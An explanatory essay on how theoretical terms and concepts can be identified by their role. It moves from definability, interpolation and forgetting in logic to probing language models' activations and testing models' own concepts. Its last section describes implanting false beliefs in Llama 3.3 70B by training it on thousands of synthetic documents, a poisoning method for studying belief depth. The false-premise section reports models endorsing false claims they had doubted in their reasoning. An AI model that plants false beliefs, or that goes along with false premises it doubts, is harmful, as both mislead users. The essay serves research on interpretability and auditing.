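Padoa's method shows that a definition does not exist. The logician Evert Beth proved the converse for first-order logic, in which we can say "every thing" and "some thing" but not "every property" or "some property". If no two models of the theory agree on the O-terms but disagree on the concept, the theory implies an explicit definition of the concept in O-terms.

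We can find that definition using a theorem that William Craig published in 1957. If one first-order sentence implies another, there is a sentence, called an *interpolant*, that uses only the vocabulary the two share. The first sentence implies the interpolant, which implies the second. For example, "There are cats, and all cats are big and green" implies "Something big is a cat or a dog." One interpolant is "There is a big cat."

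To apply this to ghosts, we make a copy of the enlarged theory in which "ghost*" replaces "ghost" and the O-terms stay the same. If the O-terms fix the concept, the two theories together imply that every ghost is a ghost*. Equivalently, "the theory is true and x is a ghost" implies "if the copy is true, x is a ghost*". These two statements share only O-terms, so Craig's theorem provides an O-description, such as "x is in the house and makes a noise", that follows from the first and implies the second. Every ghost fits this description, and everything that fits it is a ghost*. If we remove the asterisk, the description defines "ghost".

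A program can carry out these steps. Wernhard (2025), in *Interpolation with Automated First-Order Reasoning*, explains how to convert a theorem prover's proof into an interpolant. But if the concept has no definition, the search for a proof may never end, because no program can always determine whether one first-order statement follows from others.

A concept that passes the test cannot have two realizers, which removes Lewis's problem of ties, but it may still have none. Failing the test is normal. Van Benthem (2025) remarks in *Definability and Interpolation in Philosophy* that a scientific theory's observable facts seldom fix its theoretical terms. Lewis also required a theory to have one realizer only in the actual world, whereas Beth's theorem is about every possible model.

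Beth's theorem also bears on the claim that two acts can't differ morally unless they differ in some non-moral way. If a first-order theory of morality guaranteed this, it would also imply a definition of "right" in non-moral terms. Someone who accepts the claim but rejects every such definition must therefore deny that a first-order theory can capture morality.

### Running Ackermann's lemma on the ghost theory

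A Ramsey sentence that begins "There is a property such that" belongs to second-order logic, which can quantify over properties and relations as well as individuals. *Second-order quantifier elimination* means finding an equivalent first-order sentence that no longer mentions the unknown property. One of the main tools is a rule Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1935.

Let N(x) mean that x makes a noise and H(x) that x is in the house. The Ramsey sentence of the ghost theory is

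∃p [∀x (p(x) → (N(x) ∧ H(x))) ∧ ∃x p(x)]

The first part says that everything with property p makes a noise and is in the house, and the second that something has p. Ackermann's lemma applies to sentences of this form:

∃p [∀x (p(x) → A(x)) ∧ B(p)]   is equivalent to   B(A)

Here B(A) is B with A in place of p throughout. The description A must not mention p, and p must occur only *positively* in B, which means under an even number of negations, so that B stays true if we let p apply to more things.

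Suppose some property p makes the left side true. Everything with p fits A, so we can extend p to everything that fits A without making B false. Conversely, if B(A) is true, we can choose A as the property p.

In the ghost theory, A(x) is "x makes a noise and is in the house" and B(p) is "something has p". The lemma gives

∃x (N(x) ∧ H(x))

which says that something in the house makes a noise. Earlier we needed an argument about stairs to reach this result, but here we only had to substitute one expression for another.

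A second version of the lemma covers theories that specify which things *must* have the property. For example, eliminating "ghost" from "Every spirit is a ghost" and "Every ghost makes a noise" leaves "Every spirit makes a noise".

An auditor can use elimination to detect roles that are too easy to fill. If a program succeeded in eliminating "witch" and "hexed" from the village theory, the result would be equivalent to "There is at least one villager", which shows that the theory claims almost nothing. In an even simpler case from Wernhard, "There is a property that something has and something lacks" reduces to "There are at least two things", as Newman's objection would lead us to expect. Elimination can also help with Ramsey's difference test, since we can eliminate the T-terms from the theory with and without a claim and compare the results.

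In 1922 Heinrich Behmann described a method that always works if every predicate applies to one thing at a time, as "ghost" and "makes a noise" do. No method works for all theories with relations, because some second-order sentences have no first-order equivalent. The program DLS tries to rewrite a sentence so that Ackermann's lemma applies, and reports failure if it can't. Another program, SCAN, derives consequences until it can drop the unwanted predicate, but it may run forever.

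### Forgetting a term

A less demanding task is to find a theory that doesn't use the unwanted term but has the same consequences in the remaining vocabulary. Computer scientists call this *forgetting* the term. Logicians call the new theory a *uniform interpolant*, because this one theory is an interpolant for every consequence that doesn't mention the term.

Lutz and Wolter (2011), in *Foundations for Uniform Interpolation and Forgetting in Expressive Description Logics*, illustrate this with a theory of universities. Every university has an undergraduate student and a graduate student, nobody is both, and no university is a student of either kind. If we forget "graduate", it still follows that every university has an undergraduate and a student who is neither an undergraduate nor a university, and therefore that it has two different students.

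In the example of the endless row of lamps, the Ramsey sentence was false although all the theory's first-order O-consequences were true. Van Benthem gives a shorter version about the natural numbers. The theory contains all the first-order truths about their order, with "less than" as the only O-term. It also has a T-term, say "special", and claims that some number is special and that there is no smallest special number.

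Every descending sequence of natural numbers ends, so no set of them fits this role, and the Ramsey sentence is false of them. The first-order O-consequences are still true, because every first-order sentence true of the natural numbers is also true of a longer series whose extra elements include an endless descent.

Van Benthem calls a theory *Ramsey-eliminable* if every structure that satisfies its first-order O-consequences can also be given properties that fit its T-terms. The ghost theory is Ramsey-eliminable because its Ramsey sentence is equivalent to a first-order sentence. If a structure can't be given such properties, we can always add objects so that it can, as in the longer series of numbers, but van Benthem points out that this introduces theoretical objects as well as theoretical properties.

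This difference doesn't matter for a house or a village with finitely many things in it. First-order sentences can describe a finite collection completely, including how many things it contains, so if such a collection satisfies all the first-order O-consequences, it also satisfies the Ramsey sentence.

### When there is no strongest consequence

A theory can also have O-consequences that no single sentence sums up. Suppose we forget "earlier than" in a theory in which moments form a line with no first or last moment. The theory implies that there are at least two moments, at least three, and so on. Together, these consequences mean that there are infinitely many moments, but no first-order sentence can express this without a word such as "earlier".

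To see why, suppose some sentence S meant that there are infinitely many moments. Then "not S" would mean that there are finitely many. "Not S" would be consistent with any finite number of the claims "there are at least two", "there are at least three" and so on, because a large enough finite set of moments satisfies them all. By the compactness theorem of first-order logic, "not S" would then be consistent with the whole infinite list, which is impossible.

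Van Benthem reports that Craig tried to prove that a strongest consequence always exists, then settled for proving the interpolation theorem. Strongest consequences do always exist in propositional logic, which connects whole sentences with words such as "and" and "not". But propositional logic can't express "every ghost makes a noise" as a claim about individual ghosts.

*Description logics* can express much less than first-order logic, but programs can decide what follows from their axioms. A standard one, ALC, combines concepts with "and", "or" and "not", and can describe things by their relations to other things, as in "has a child who is a doctor" or "has only children who are doctors".

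Forgetting can fail in ALC too. Suppose every villager is a person, and every person has a parent who is a person. If we forget "person", the result must still imply that every villager has a parent, who has a parent, and so on forever. No finite set of ALC axioms using only the remaining terms can express this.

Lutz and Wolter proved that a program can decide whether a uniform interpolant exists in ALC, but the time needed grows doubly exponentially with the size of the ontology in the worst case. When an interpolant exists, even the smallest one can be triply exponential in the size of the ontology. This showed that an algorithm published in 2010 was wrong, because its results never grew more than doubly exponentially.

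Jung, Koopmann and Knorr (2025), in *Interpolation in Knowledge Representation*, explain where this growth comes from, using a simpler description logic called EL. In their example, the terms we want to forget act as the digits of a binary counter. With n digits, a short ontology can count the levels of a branching tree up to 2ⁿ, and state that whatever is at the top of a complete tree belongs to a certain concept. Each endpoint of the tree can have either of two labels. Without the counter, we need a separate axiom for every way of labelling the endpoints, which makes at least

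2^(2^(2ⁿ))

axioms. For n = 3, the tree has 256 endpoints and the number of axioms is about 10⁷⁷. Theoretical terms can therefore save an enormous amount of space even when they add nothing to what we can say about the O-terms.

### A diagnosis that civilians lack

A description logic can be unable to express part of a Ramsey sentence, even in small finite cases. *Whereof One Cannot Explain, Thereof One Must Invent* (Wu, Schmidt and Zhao, 2026) distinguishes *weak forgetting*, which preserves the consequences that a chosen language can express, from *strong forgetting*, which preserves what the Ramsey sentence requires. Two of its axioms about the influenza pandemic of 1918–1919 show the difference: every returning soldier has a diagnosis of influenza, and no civilian in a certain group has one.

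Forgetting "influenza" in ALC leaves the claims that every returning soldier has some diagnosis and that no returning soldier is one of these civilians. Ackermann's lemma gives the stronger result that every returning soldier has a diagnosis that none of these civilians has. ALC can't express this because it can follow the relation "diagnosed with" from a patient to a disease but not from the disease back to other patients.

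Suppose a hospital has one soldier and one such civilian, and both have the same single diagnosis. This case satisfies everything that ALC preserves but makes the Ramsey sentence false, since the diagnosis can't both be and not be influenza. An auditor who uses weak forgetting could therefore miss a commitment that matters to a real hospital.

### How the programs perform

Worst-case results are poor predictors of how forgetting performs on ordinary ontologies. In early experiments with SNOMED CT and a cancer vocabulary, Konev, Walther and Wolter found that forgetting was often feasible in EL. In *Tracking Logical Difference in Large-Scale Ontologies* (Zhao, Alghamdi and colleagues, 2019), a new method for ALC succeeded in more than 90% of tests and could handle ontologies as large as these two.

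Two of the best-known programs are LETHE and FAME. LETHE combines Ackermann's lemma with resolution, a standard way of deriving consequences, while FAME relies mainly on the lemma. *Finding Small Proofs for Description Logic Entailments* (2020) notes that LETHE is theoretically guaranteed to give a correct and complete result, while FAME may fail to forget a term. LETHE can handle cases with no ordinary uniform interpolant by describing an endless series with a special operator or by keeping some auxiliary terms in the result. Jung, Koopmann and Knorr add that it may do this even when a simpler answer exists, and that nobody has found a practical way to check this on realistic ontologies.

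UI-FAME, a successor to FAME based on a related method, is not guaranteed to succeed. But when Wu, Deng and colleagues (2020) compared it with LETHE on the ALC parts of 494 real ontologies, UI-FAME succeeded more often.

*Efficient Computation of General Modules for ALC Ontologies (Extended Version)* (2023) tested a way to make LETHE faster. A program called GEMO first replaces the ontology with a simpler one that has the same consequences in the chosen vocabulary. In 80% of the cases where GEMO succeeded, its output was already a uniform interpolant. In the rest, LETHE computed one from GEMO's output 94% of the time. The combination also solved 36% of the cases in which LETHE failed on its own. Its median running time was about two seconds, and the longest run took nearly ten minutes.

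Some of the results were still too long for a person to read, so an auditor who wants to know what a theory assumes may sometimes get a correct answer but be unable to use it. The longest axiom in LETHE's results was 26,840 symbols long, and the longest in FAME's was 130,700. These were extreme cases, since the longest axiom in a typical result was only 4 symbols long for LETHE and 6 for FAME.

In the newest evaluation, Wu, Schmidt and Zhao tested a method they developed for strong forgetting. The method always succeeds for a version of ALC that can follow relations in both directions, provided that the definitions aren't circular. They used it to find explanations for observations, a task that involves forgetting, in 547 real ontologies. Their program was on average 36% faster than the only existing alternative.

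In 20–29% of the tests, the method needed new concepts without ordinary names. For example, it might introduce "U" for an unidentified kind of influenza that returning soldiers had. These concepts work much like the variables in a Ramsey sentence. The program can remove the word "influenza", but the result still implies that something has a certain role, and an auditor still has to look for it.

### What the programs take as given

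All these programs start from axioms that somebody has supplied, and they preserve the consequences of any mistake in those axioms, such as the assumption that heat is a fluid. Butterfield and Gomes stress that Lewis's method needs a second theory, which describes the realizer independently of the first. A forgetting program uses only the ontology it is given, so somebody has to supply that second theory too.

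Somebody also has to choose which terms to forget, because the axioms don't mark which words are T-terms and which are O-terms. If a program forgot only "diamond", the programmers' assumption about atoms would stay hidden, just as it does when we Ramsify that word alone.

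## Finding a neural network's concepts by their role

A forgetting program starts from axioms, but a trained neural network doesn't contain any. It contains a huge set of numbers that training has adjusted until the network does its task well. When the network processes a text, each layer computes another list of numbers, called *activations*. If the network has anything like a concept of truth or of diamond, the concept is presumably a pattern in these activations, but the pattern isn't labeled.

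### Turning platitudes into a loss

Kaarel Hänni (2023), writing for a team of six researchers that included June Ku, proposed finding such patterns by their role. We first write down relations that one or more concepts should satisfy. We then turn these relations into a *loss*, a number that is larger the more a candidate violates them, and search for a *feature* that minimizes it. A feature is something we can calculate from the activations in a simple way.

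Hänni compares finding a network's concepts by their role to Ramsification, using a toy theory in which electrons have charge, charged things tickle you and electrons cause lightning. We choose meanings for "electron" and "charge" that make these sentences wrong in as few cases as possible. This version allows for near-realizers from the start, since a feature with a small loss nearly fits the role.

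Searching for a concept by its role doesn't require labelled examples, which helps when nobody knows the right labels. Suppose we want to know how much value a network assigns to various outcomes, but we have no correct answers to train a detector on. We know that an even chance of two outcomes should be worth the average of their values, so we can search for a feature that obeys this rule.

However, as Hänni points out, the expectation of any quantity obeys this averaging rule. For example, an even chance of 10 or 20 millimetres of rain gives an expected rainfall of 15 millimetres. A feature that tracks expected rainfall would therefore fit the role of value, even if the network's choices did not depend on rain.

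Hänni thought some convoluted candidate would probably always fit, and suggested considering only features that the network has learned because they are useful. These features would play the same role as natural properties in Lewis's reply to Newman's objection. But nobody knows how to list exactly the features a network has learned. In practice, researchers search a larger set, such as all weighted sums of one layer's activations, which almost always includes sums that are not features. The team had not yet run any of the new experiments Hänni proposed, and the main example came from earlier work on truth.

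### The truth probe

A language model that learns to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) tested whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones even when its output is false.

The method starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?" For each question, we write one text that answers "Yes" and another that answers "No", and record the model's activations for both. A *probe*, a small formula with adjustable weights, turns each text's activations into a number between 0 and 1. This number is meant to be the probability that the text's answer is true. Let p⁺ be the number for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the number for the "No" text.

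Training adjusts the probe's weights to satisfy two conditions. A statement and its negation should get opposite values, so p⁺ and p⁻ should add up to 1. The values should also be close to 0 or 1. The loss for one question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

where "min" means the smaller of the two numbers. The total loss is the average over all questions. Here are some examples:

| p⁺ | p⁻ | Penalty for inconsistency | Penalty for lack of confidence | Loss |
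|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |

Without the penalty for lack of confidence, a probe could get a perfect score by giving every text 0.5. To answer a yes-or-no question, we average p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, where p⁺ is the probe's output for the text that answers "Yes" and p⁻ is its output for the text that answers "No". If p⁺ is 0.9 and p⁻ is 0.2, the average is 0.85, which is above 0.5, so the answer is "Yes".

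A probe could also satisfy both conditions perfectly by detecting only whether a text ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues took each text's activations and subtracted the average for all texts with the same ending.

Swapping the values 0.9 and 0.2 gives the opposite answer but the same loss. "True" and "false" are therefore interchangeable in this role, just as "right" and "wrong" were when folk morality had only internal role clauses. Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling gave the higher accuracy, but noted that conjunctions could in principle show which label means "true". "A and B" is true only if both parts are true, and swapping true with false would make "and" behave like "or".

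The researchers tested six models on ten sets of questions, and left one model out of the averages because it had trained on most of the same data. The probe averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' own answers, corrected for a bias towards one option, averaged 67.2%, and a probe trained on the correct answers averaged 83.7%. When the researchers put questions with wrong answers at the start of the prompt, one model's own accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but the probe's accuracy on that model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%.

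The two conditions may not explain the method's success. Burns and colleagues also tried a method that ignores both conditions and divides the questions along the direction in which the paired activations differ most. It was right 70.1% of the time.

### Arbitrary features that fit

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that any yes-or-no property of the questions can satisfy both conditions perfectly. For example, suppose a probe sets p⁺ to 1 and p⁻ to 0 when a question contains an even number of letters, and swaps the values otherwise. Then p⁺ always equals 1 − p⁻ and the smaller value is always 0, so the loss is 0. This probe answers "Yes" to exactly those questions with an even number of letters.

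There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to answer ten yes-or-no questions, and each fits this role of truth as well as the correct answers do, because the two conditions only describe how the values relate to one another. Newman's objection works the same way.

An imperfect probe is no safer. Farquhar and colleagues proved that we can take any probe, choose any set of questions, and replace p⁺ and p⁻ with 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ for those questions without changing the loss. (This requires a small correction to the confidence penalty, which otherwise favours low values.)

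The proofs don't show that training will produce an arbitrary probe, or that a simple formula can express one. To see what happens in practice, Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to half of a set of prompts about film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. With Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, the probes did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, but many identified the added word with 100% accuracy.

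In a more realistic version, each prompt also gave an opinion of the review from someone called Alice, randomly set to positive or negative. The probes then predicted Alice's opinion instead of the reviewer's. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes may only have detected whether the last word of the prompt matched the word for Alice's opinion. In a model with extra training in following instructions, the effect appeared only when the prompt repeated Alice's opinion several times.

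In a subtler test, the prompt showed Alice giving wrong answers whenever a text was about a company, but didn't include her answer to the final question. Almost half of the probes gave the wrong answer about companies, although simpler methods usually got it right. Probes trained on correct answers worked well throughout these experiments, so the activations contained the right information, but the role was not enough to identify it.

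An auditor would naturally respond by adding platitudes. Hänni suggests requiring a feature to obey the rules of logic and probability, so that if "A" and "if A then B" both get high values, "B" must too. Farquhar and colleagues expect this to exclude features like "Banana", but not the beliefs of people the model can imitate. A model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what different political groups and cultures believe, and those beliefs may be as consistent as its own. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), a follow-up to the truth probe, also starts from the problem that the most prominent feature left after removing the "Yes" and "No" endings may not be knowledge.

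We could also add a few labelled examples, such as "2 + 2 = 4" marked as true. These would help just as ripe tomatoes helped with "red". But accurate labels are hard to get when the system knows things people don't, which is when we would most want the probe.

### When any network runs any algorithm

A probe can detect a feature that the network never uses. To find out which features it uses, researchers often change its activations and observe the effect. In *causal abstraction*, they write a simple algorithm and test whether changes to the network have the same effects as the corresponding changes to the algorithm.

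Suppose the task is to look at two pairs of pictures and say whether both pairs match or both fail to match. A simple algorithm checks each pair and answers "yes" if the two results agree. When both pairs match, we can change its answer from "yes" to "no" by replacing its result for the second pair with the result from another input whose second pair didn't match. Researchers make the equivalent swap inside the network and see whether its answer changes too.

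A network rarely stores such a result in one neuron, so researchers train an *alignment map*, a reversible function that describes a layer's activations in new coordinates. They swap some of these coordinates between two inputs, then convert the result back into activations.

These tests involve causes, which Papineau recommended keeping among the O-terms to avoid Newman's objection. Even so, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that the tests become trivial if any reversible function can serve as the alignment map. If a network solves a task, we can then map it perfectly to any algorithm for that task, under four further assumptions:

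- We could number all the possible inputs, as we could number all finite texts.
- Different inputs never produce the same activations in any layer.
- In every layer, some pattern of activations leads to each possible output.
- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.

The activations still identify the input, so a complicated enough map can in effect look up the algorithm's output after a swap and set the activations to produce it. Sutter and colleagues compare this to extreme overfitting. Requiring a causal connection doesn't exclude contrived candidates here, because the changes we make to the network can be just as contrived.

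In their experiments, powerful maps even worked on networks that couldn't do the task. One task was to complete stories like this: Juana and Kristi find a mango, and Kristi gives it to somebody. The algorithm records the order in which the names appear and uses it to choose the right one. With a powerful map, the algorithm had a 100% match with language models whose weights were still random. When the researchers allowed only rotations of the coordinates, the match improved during training roughly in step with the model's performance.

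Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, relate this theorem to older arguments by Hilary Putnam and John Searle that, on a naive account of what it takes to run a program, almost any physical object runs almost any program. Geiger and colleagues discuss several restrictions, such as allowing only simple maps, counting only natural parts of the system, or relying on an independent account of what those parts represent.

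They are still inclined to accept that a system runs an algorithm if any map at all connects the two, but they deny that this always explains much. To explain the system well, the algorithm should help predict what the system will do with new inputs. A child who can compare pairs of shapes with pairs of faces by this method should also be able to compare pairs of arrows. The mango maps did badly on this test, and failed when the new stories used names that had not appeared in training.

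Testing on new inputs rules out maps that are little more than long lists, but it doesn't rule out simple features that are wrong. A probe that detects "Banana", for example, will work equally well on new film reviews.

### Features with two halves

Limiting the maps to simple ones is not completely safe either. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) showed that even linear maps, which only rotate, stretch and mix coordinates, can find a concept that the network doesn't use.

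The researchers began with a deliberately absurd rule that sentences about a man need a singular verb and sentences about a woman need a plural one. No competent language model follows this rule, but a model's activations may differ along one direction according to the subject's gender, and pushing them along another direction may make a plural verb more likely. A map can combine the two directions into one coordinate. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman into one about a man then makes the verb plural, as if the model followed the rule. The researchers trained such a map on a real language model and called the result a *parasite feature*.

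A less obvious case involves addition. To add 27 and 64, a person carries a one because 7 and 4 make more than 9. Replacing that one with the zero carried in 18 + 11 would change the answer from 91 to 81. Researchers used a linear map to find a feature in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta, whose replacement changed the model's answers in this way. But removing the part of the activations that contained the feature lowered the model's accuracy at addition only from 99.1% to 98.8%. This is strong evidence that the model doesn't use the feature to add, but not proof, because models can sometimes compensate for a missing part.

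In Jackson's terms, the input clause for "carry" is that the units add up to more than 9, and the output clause is that the tens digit goes up by one. One direction satisfied the input clause and another satisfied the output clause, but the map joined them, which made them look like a single direction that satisfied both.

The same researchers suggest a way to detect such cases. When the model uses a concept, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, the direction that distinguishes the inputs can line up with the direction that changes the output. For the parasite features, the two directions were at right angles. Allowing only rotations makes parasites harder to find, but Sutter and colleagues proved that parasites can still occur under stricter conditions.

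### Ku's search for beliefs and values

June Ku had already designed a search of this kind for human brains. *Formal Metaethics and Metasemantics for AI Alignment* (Ku 2019) introduces MetaEthical.AI, a program that defines an ethical goal for an AI system. Hänni describes the team's proposal as very similar to one part of that program, but applied to AI models instead of brains.

Ku's program first looks for a *decision algorithm*, which describes a brain in terms of beliefs and preferences instead of physical states. The algorithm has to match the brain's causal structure, give the most compressed account of its behaviour, and interpret it charitably, which roughly means as coherent and rational. The program then works out what the beliefs and preferences are about. The most basic mental states refer to their own occurrence as sense data, and the rest combine these through logic and causation.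 Finally, the program uses the person's own standards for making decisions to determine what they should value.

Matching causal structure would be too easy a requirement on its own, for the reason Sutter and colleagues later proved, so the program also depends on compression and charity. Compression should count against contrived interpretations because they take longer to state. Charity may be less suitable for an audit, since a charitable interpreter could mistake a false assumption for a sensible one.

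Nobody could run this program on a real brain. Ku assumes unlimited computing power and a complete low-level causal model of the world and the adult brains in it. The program also requires working out how each brain would respond to every possible input. One step uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces some data. No computer can calculate this length in general, so Ku proposes approximating it. Ku thinks the rest is computable, although the difficulty may be "super-duper exponentially exponential". About 42% of the procedures had automated tests, mostly the easier ones. Ku expected others to replace parts of the theory, and hoped this would be "more like replacing Newtonian mechanics than phlogiston".

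### An occupant is not a realizer

Suppose we search a language model for the role of "ghost" and find a feature that responds whenever a text describes a dead person who lingers in a house and walks through walls. The feature occupies that role inside the model even though ghosts don't exist, because the model learned from stories and the feature detects ghost stories.

Hänni acknowledges that the search finds a model's representation of a concept, but thinks this is enough if we can work back from the representation to the concept. For example, we can learn whether something has charge from whether the model represents it as charged. This works only if the model is right about charge. Geiger and colleagues count something as a representation only if it can be wrong, so finding a representation can't show that the world contains what it represents. Even a perfect truth probe would detect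 only what a model represents as true, and a model trained on the chemistry of 1800 would presumably represent "Heat is a fluid" as true.

The search could still help with Arbital's problem of "unknown representation", which is to find diamonds in the machine's model. It might even show which platitude has failed, because each relation adds its own penalty to the loss. After the diamond machine discovers nuclear physics, a feature for six-proton nuclei might satisfy every relation we wrote down for carbon atoms except having no parts. The auditor would then know that only this assumption was missing from the machine's model. None of these experiments attempted anything like this, and the auditor would first have to rule out parasites and other chance fits.

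## Whether a language model can list and test its own platitudes

A language model can write a list of platitudes in seconds. If asked what people take for granted about ghosts, it will write that they were once alive, haunt particular places and walk through walls. An auditor can Ramsify these sentences, which is much easier than searching the model's activations for a pattern that fits the role they describe. But the model learned from many descriptions of ghosts, so it could produce this list even if it used the concept differently in other tasks.

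To check what its own concept assumes, a model has to list the platitudes about it, apply the concept consistently with them, and identify which of them its use of the concept depends on. A model, like a person, can have some of these abilities without the others, as may have been true of physicists who used the old definition of momentum.

### Definitions that models can't follow

A teacher can test whether a pupil understands haiku by asking for a definition, because somebody who can explain the five-seven-five syllable pattern can usually recognize a haiku too. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) argues that this inference is unreliable for language models. People misunderstand a concept in a few predictable ways, so a few well-chosen questions can rule them all out. A model might answer the same questions correctly and still misuse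 the concept in ways that no person would. The paper calls this potemkin understanding, after the villages that were supposedly only painted fronts.

They asked seven models from 2024 and early 2025 to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, such as slant rhyme and the sunk cost fallacy. The models defined 94.2% of them correctly. They then tested how well each model used the concepts it had defined correctly. The models failed 40% of the time both when producing an example that met certain conditions and when editing one. When they had to say whether something was an example, they were wrong a little over a quarter of the time, compared with half for guessing. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly, filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and then recognized that it didn't rhyme.

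Some of this gap may reflect a lack of skill rather than a lack of understanding, since many people who can define a sonnet can't write one. Mancoridis and colleagues replied with examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make.

A model that misapplies its definition might have a consistent concept that differs from the definition, or no consistent concept at all. To find out which, the researchers asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept, then asked them in a separate conversation whether that answer was an example of the concept. They scored disagreement on a scale where 0 means none and 1 means as much as guessing would produce. GPT-4o scored 0.64, so it contradicted itself about a third of the time. If a model's use of a word is that unstable, there is no single pattern for a list of platitudes to describe.

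DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, scored only 0.04, yet it failed 52% of the editing tasks. This case is more useful to an auditor because the model seems to have a fairly stable concept, but its own definition doesn't describe that concept well. Newer models may do better on all these tasks, so an auditor would have to repeat the test on the model being audited.

### Allen's classification procedures

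Models do much better when someone gives them the definition and tells them to follow it. Allen (2023) tried this in *Conceptual engineering using large language models*. Conceptual engineers are philosophers who design or improve concepts. One of them, Jennifer Nado, proposed that they should produce *classification procedures*. A classification procedure is any set of steps that sorts things into members and non-members of a category.

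Allen's procedure gives GPT-4 the name of a concept, a definition, and a short description of a person or thing. The model first writes an argument about whether the person or thing fits the definition, using only the information in the definition. It then answers "positive" or "negative", and it has to answer "negative" if it lacks the information to be sure. In *Carnap's Robot Redux*, Allen compares this to Carnap's 1955 thought experiment of giving a robot a definition and a description and asking whether the definition applies to what is described.

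Allen tested three definitions of "planet" and three of "woman", each on 100 entries from Wikidata, a public database. Half the entries were examples of the concept according to Wikidata and half were not. GPT-4 agreed with Wikidata on 96 to 98 entries, depending on the definition.

One of the disagreements came close to being an audit result. Wikidata listed a brown dwarf, an object between a planet and a star in mass, as a planet. GPT-4 rejected that classification, partly because the definition astronomers adopted in August 2006 requires a planet to orbit *the Sun*, and nothing in the description showed that this object did. Allen thought Wikidata was arguably wrong about the brown dwarf, but the model's argument also drew attention to the definition's wording, which excludes every planet of another star.

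The results for "woman" are harder to interpret. One definition was "an adult female human being". Another, by the philosopher Sally Haslanger, requires that society subordinate the person because of bodily features that people take as evidence of a female role in reproduction. The short descriptions came from Wikipedia, whose career summaries rarely mention such subordination. GPT-4 should therefore often have answered "negative" for lack of information, but under Haslanger's definition it still accepted 48 of the 50 women. It may have relied on general knowledge about society, or it may have used its ordinary concept of a woman, so that the definition made little difference.

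An auditor could check this by replacing "woman" with an invented word throughout the prompt. If the answers changed, they had depended partly on the familiar word.

### Questions with false assumptions

To test whether models notice unstated assumptions, researchers have hidden false ones in questions. *Quantum-Audit* (2026) used 350 ordinary questions about quantum computing and 350 with a false premise. One such premise was that Shor's algorithm, a quantum method for factoring numbers, solves all problems in a much larger class. GPT-5.2 Pro answered 81.4% of the ordinary questions correctly but only 64.9% of those with a false premise. For Claude Opus 4.5, the figures were 79.7% and 65.7%. A model that can answer questions about a subject can therefore still miss a false assumption about it.

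The wording of a question also affects whether a model challenges a false claim. In *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions*, Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi (2026) turned about 13,000 claims into questions and requests that assumed the claim at five levels of strength, from a neutral question to a demand for an article with citations supporting it. Models that reasoned before answering left 26–42% of the false claims unchallenged, and 37–70% at the strongest level. In 57% of the 240 failures the researchers read, the model had expressed doubt in its reasoning before supporting the claim.

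A direct instruction to look for false assumptions may only partly solve this. In *RPCBench* (2026), which tests models on requests for recommendations, 11 models detected on average only about half of the flawed premises. When they did detect one, they could usually say where it was and respond sensibly.

Models told to be suspicious also reject true assumptions. In *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026) asked models whether individual presuppositions from questions about cancer were true. Without outside sources, Gemini 3 Flash rejected 93 of the 100 false ones but accepted only 38 of the 116 true ones. It did better on simple facts about people and places, accepting 76% of the true presuppositions when it could search the web.

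Wang and colleagues estimated from a sample of real conversations that about 13% of questions contain a false presupposition. A model that checked one presupposition in each of 100 questions from that sample, with the same error rates as Gemini had on cancer, would raise about 12 justified objections and nearly 60 mistaken ones. An auditor who used this model to find doubtful platitudes would get a list containing most of the false claims, along with many more true ones.

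A model may hold better information than its answers show. Wagner (2026), in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention*, tested five fairly small models on questions that people had asked online. The score is the chance of ranking a random question with a false premise as more doubtful than a random sound one, so guessing scores 0.5. When asked directly whether a question was sound, four models scored 0.64–0.67 and one did worse than guessing. Simple probes of the same models' activations scored 0.69–0.78. When instructed to check premises before answering, one model objected to sound and false premises alike. Giving the instruction only when a probe had flagged the question tripled the share of objections that were justified.

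All these tests use assumptions that somebody already knows to be false. A model could pass them all and still miss a false assumption that everyone shares, like the belief in 1800 that heat is a fluid.

### Changing a belief to see what depends on it

A more direct way to find out which claims a concept depends on is to make the model stop believing one of them and see what else changes. Slocum and colleagues built tools to measure how deeply a model believes something researchers have taught it, and an auditor could also use them for this test.

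In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. For each claim, another model wrote about 40,000 documents, such as news articles and textbook pages, set in a world where the claim was true. The researchers then trained Llama on these documents and the same number of ordinary web pages. For comparison, they also tried asserting the claim in the prompt and editing the parts of the network that seemed to store the fact.

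One of the claims was that people usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the usual temperature is 350°F. To see how far the belief spread, the researchers gave the model tasks that never mentioned it. They asked for code for a smart oven, safety rules for a commercial bakery, and an estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how quickly hot ovens wear out. Training and prompting both changed the answers to questions like these, but direct editing mostly did not.

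However, the prompted model often abandoned the claim when the researchers told it to answer from common sense and first principles, or had another model argue against it. The trained model usually kept the claim. For an auditor, this is the difference between *supposing* that a platitude is false and *believing* that it is.

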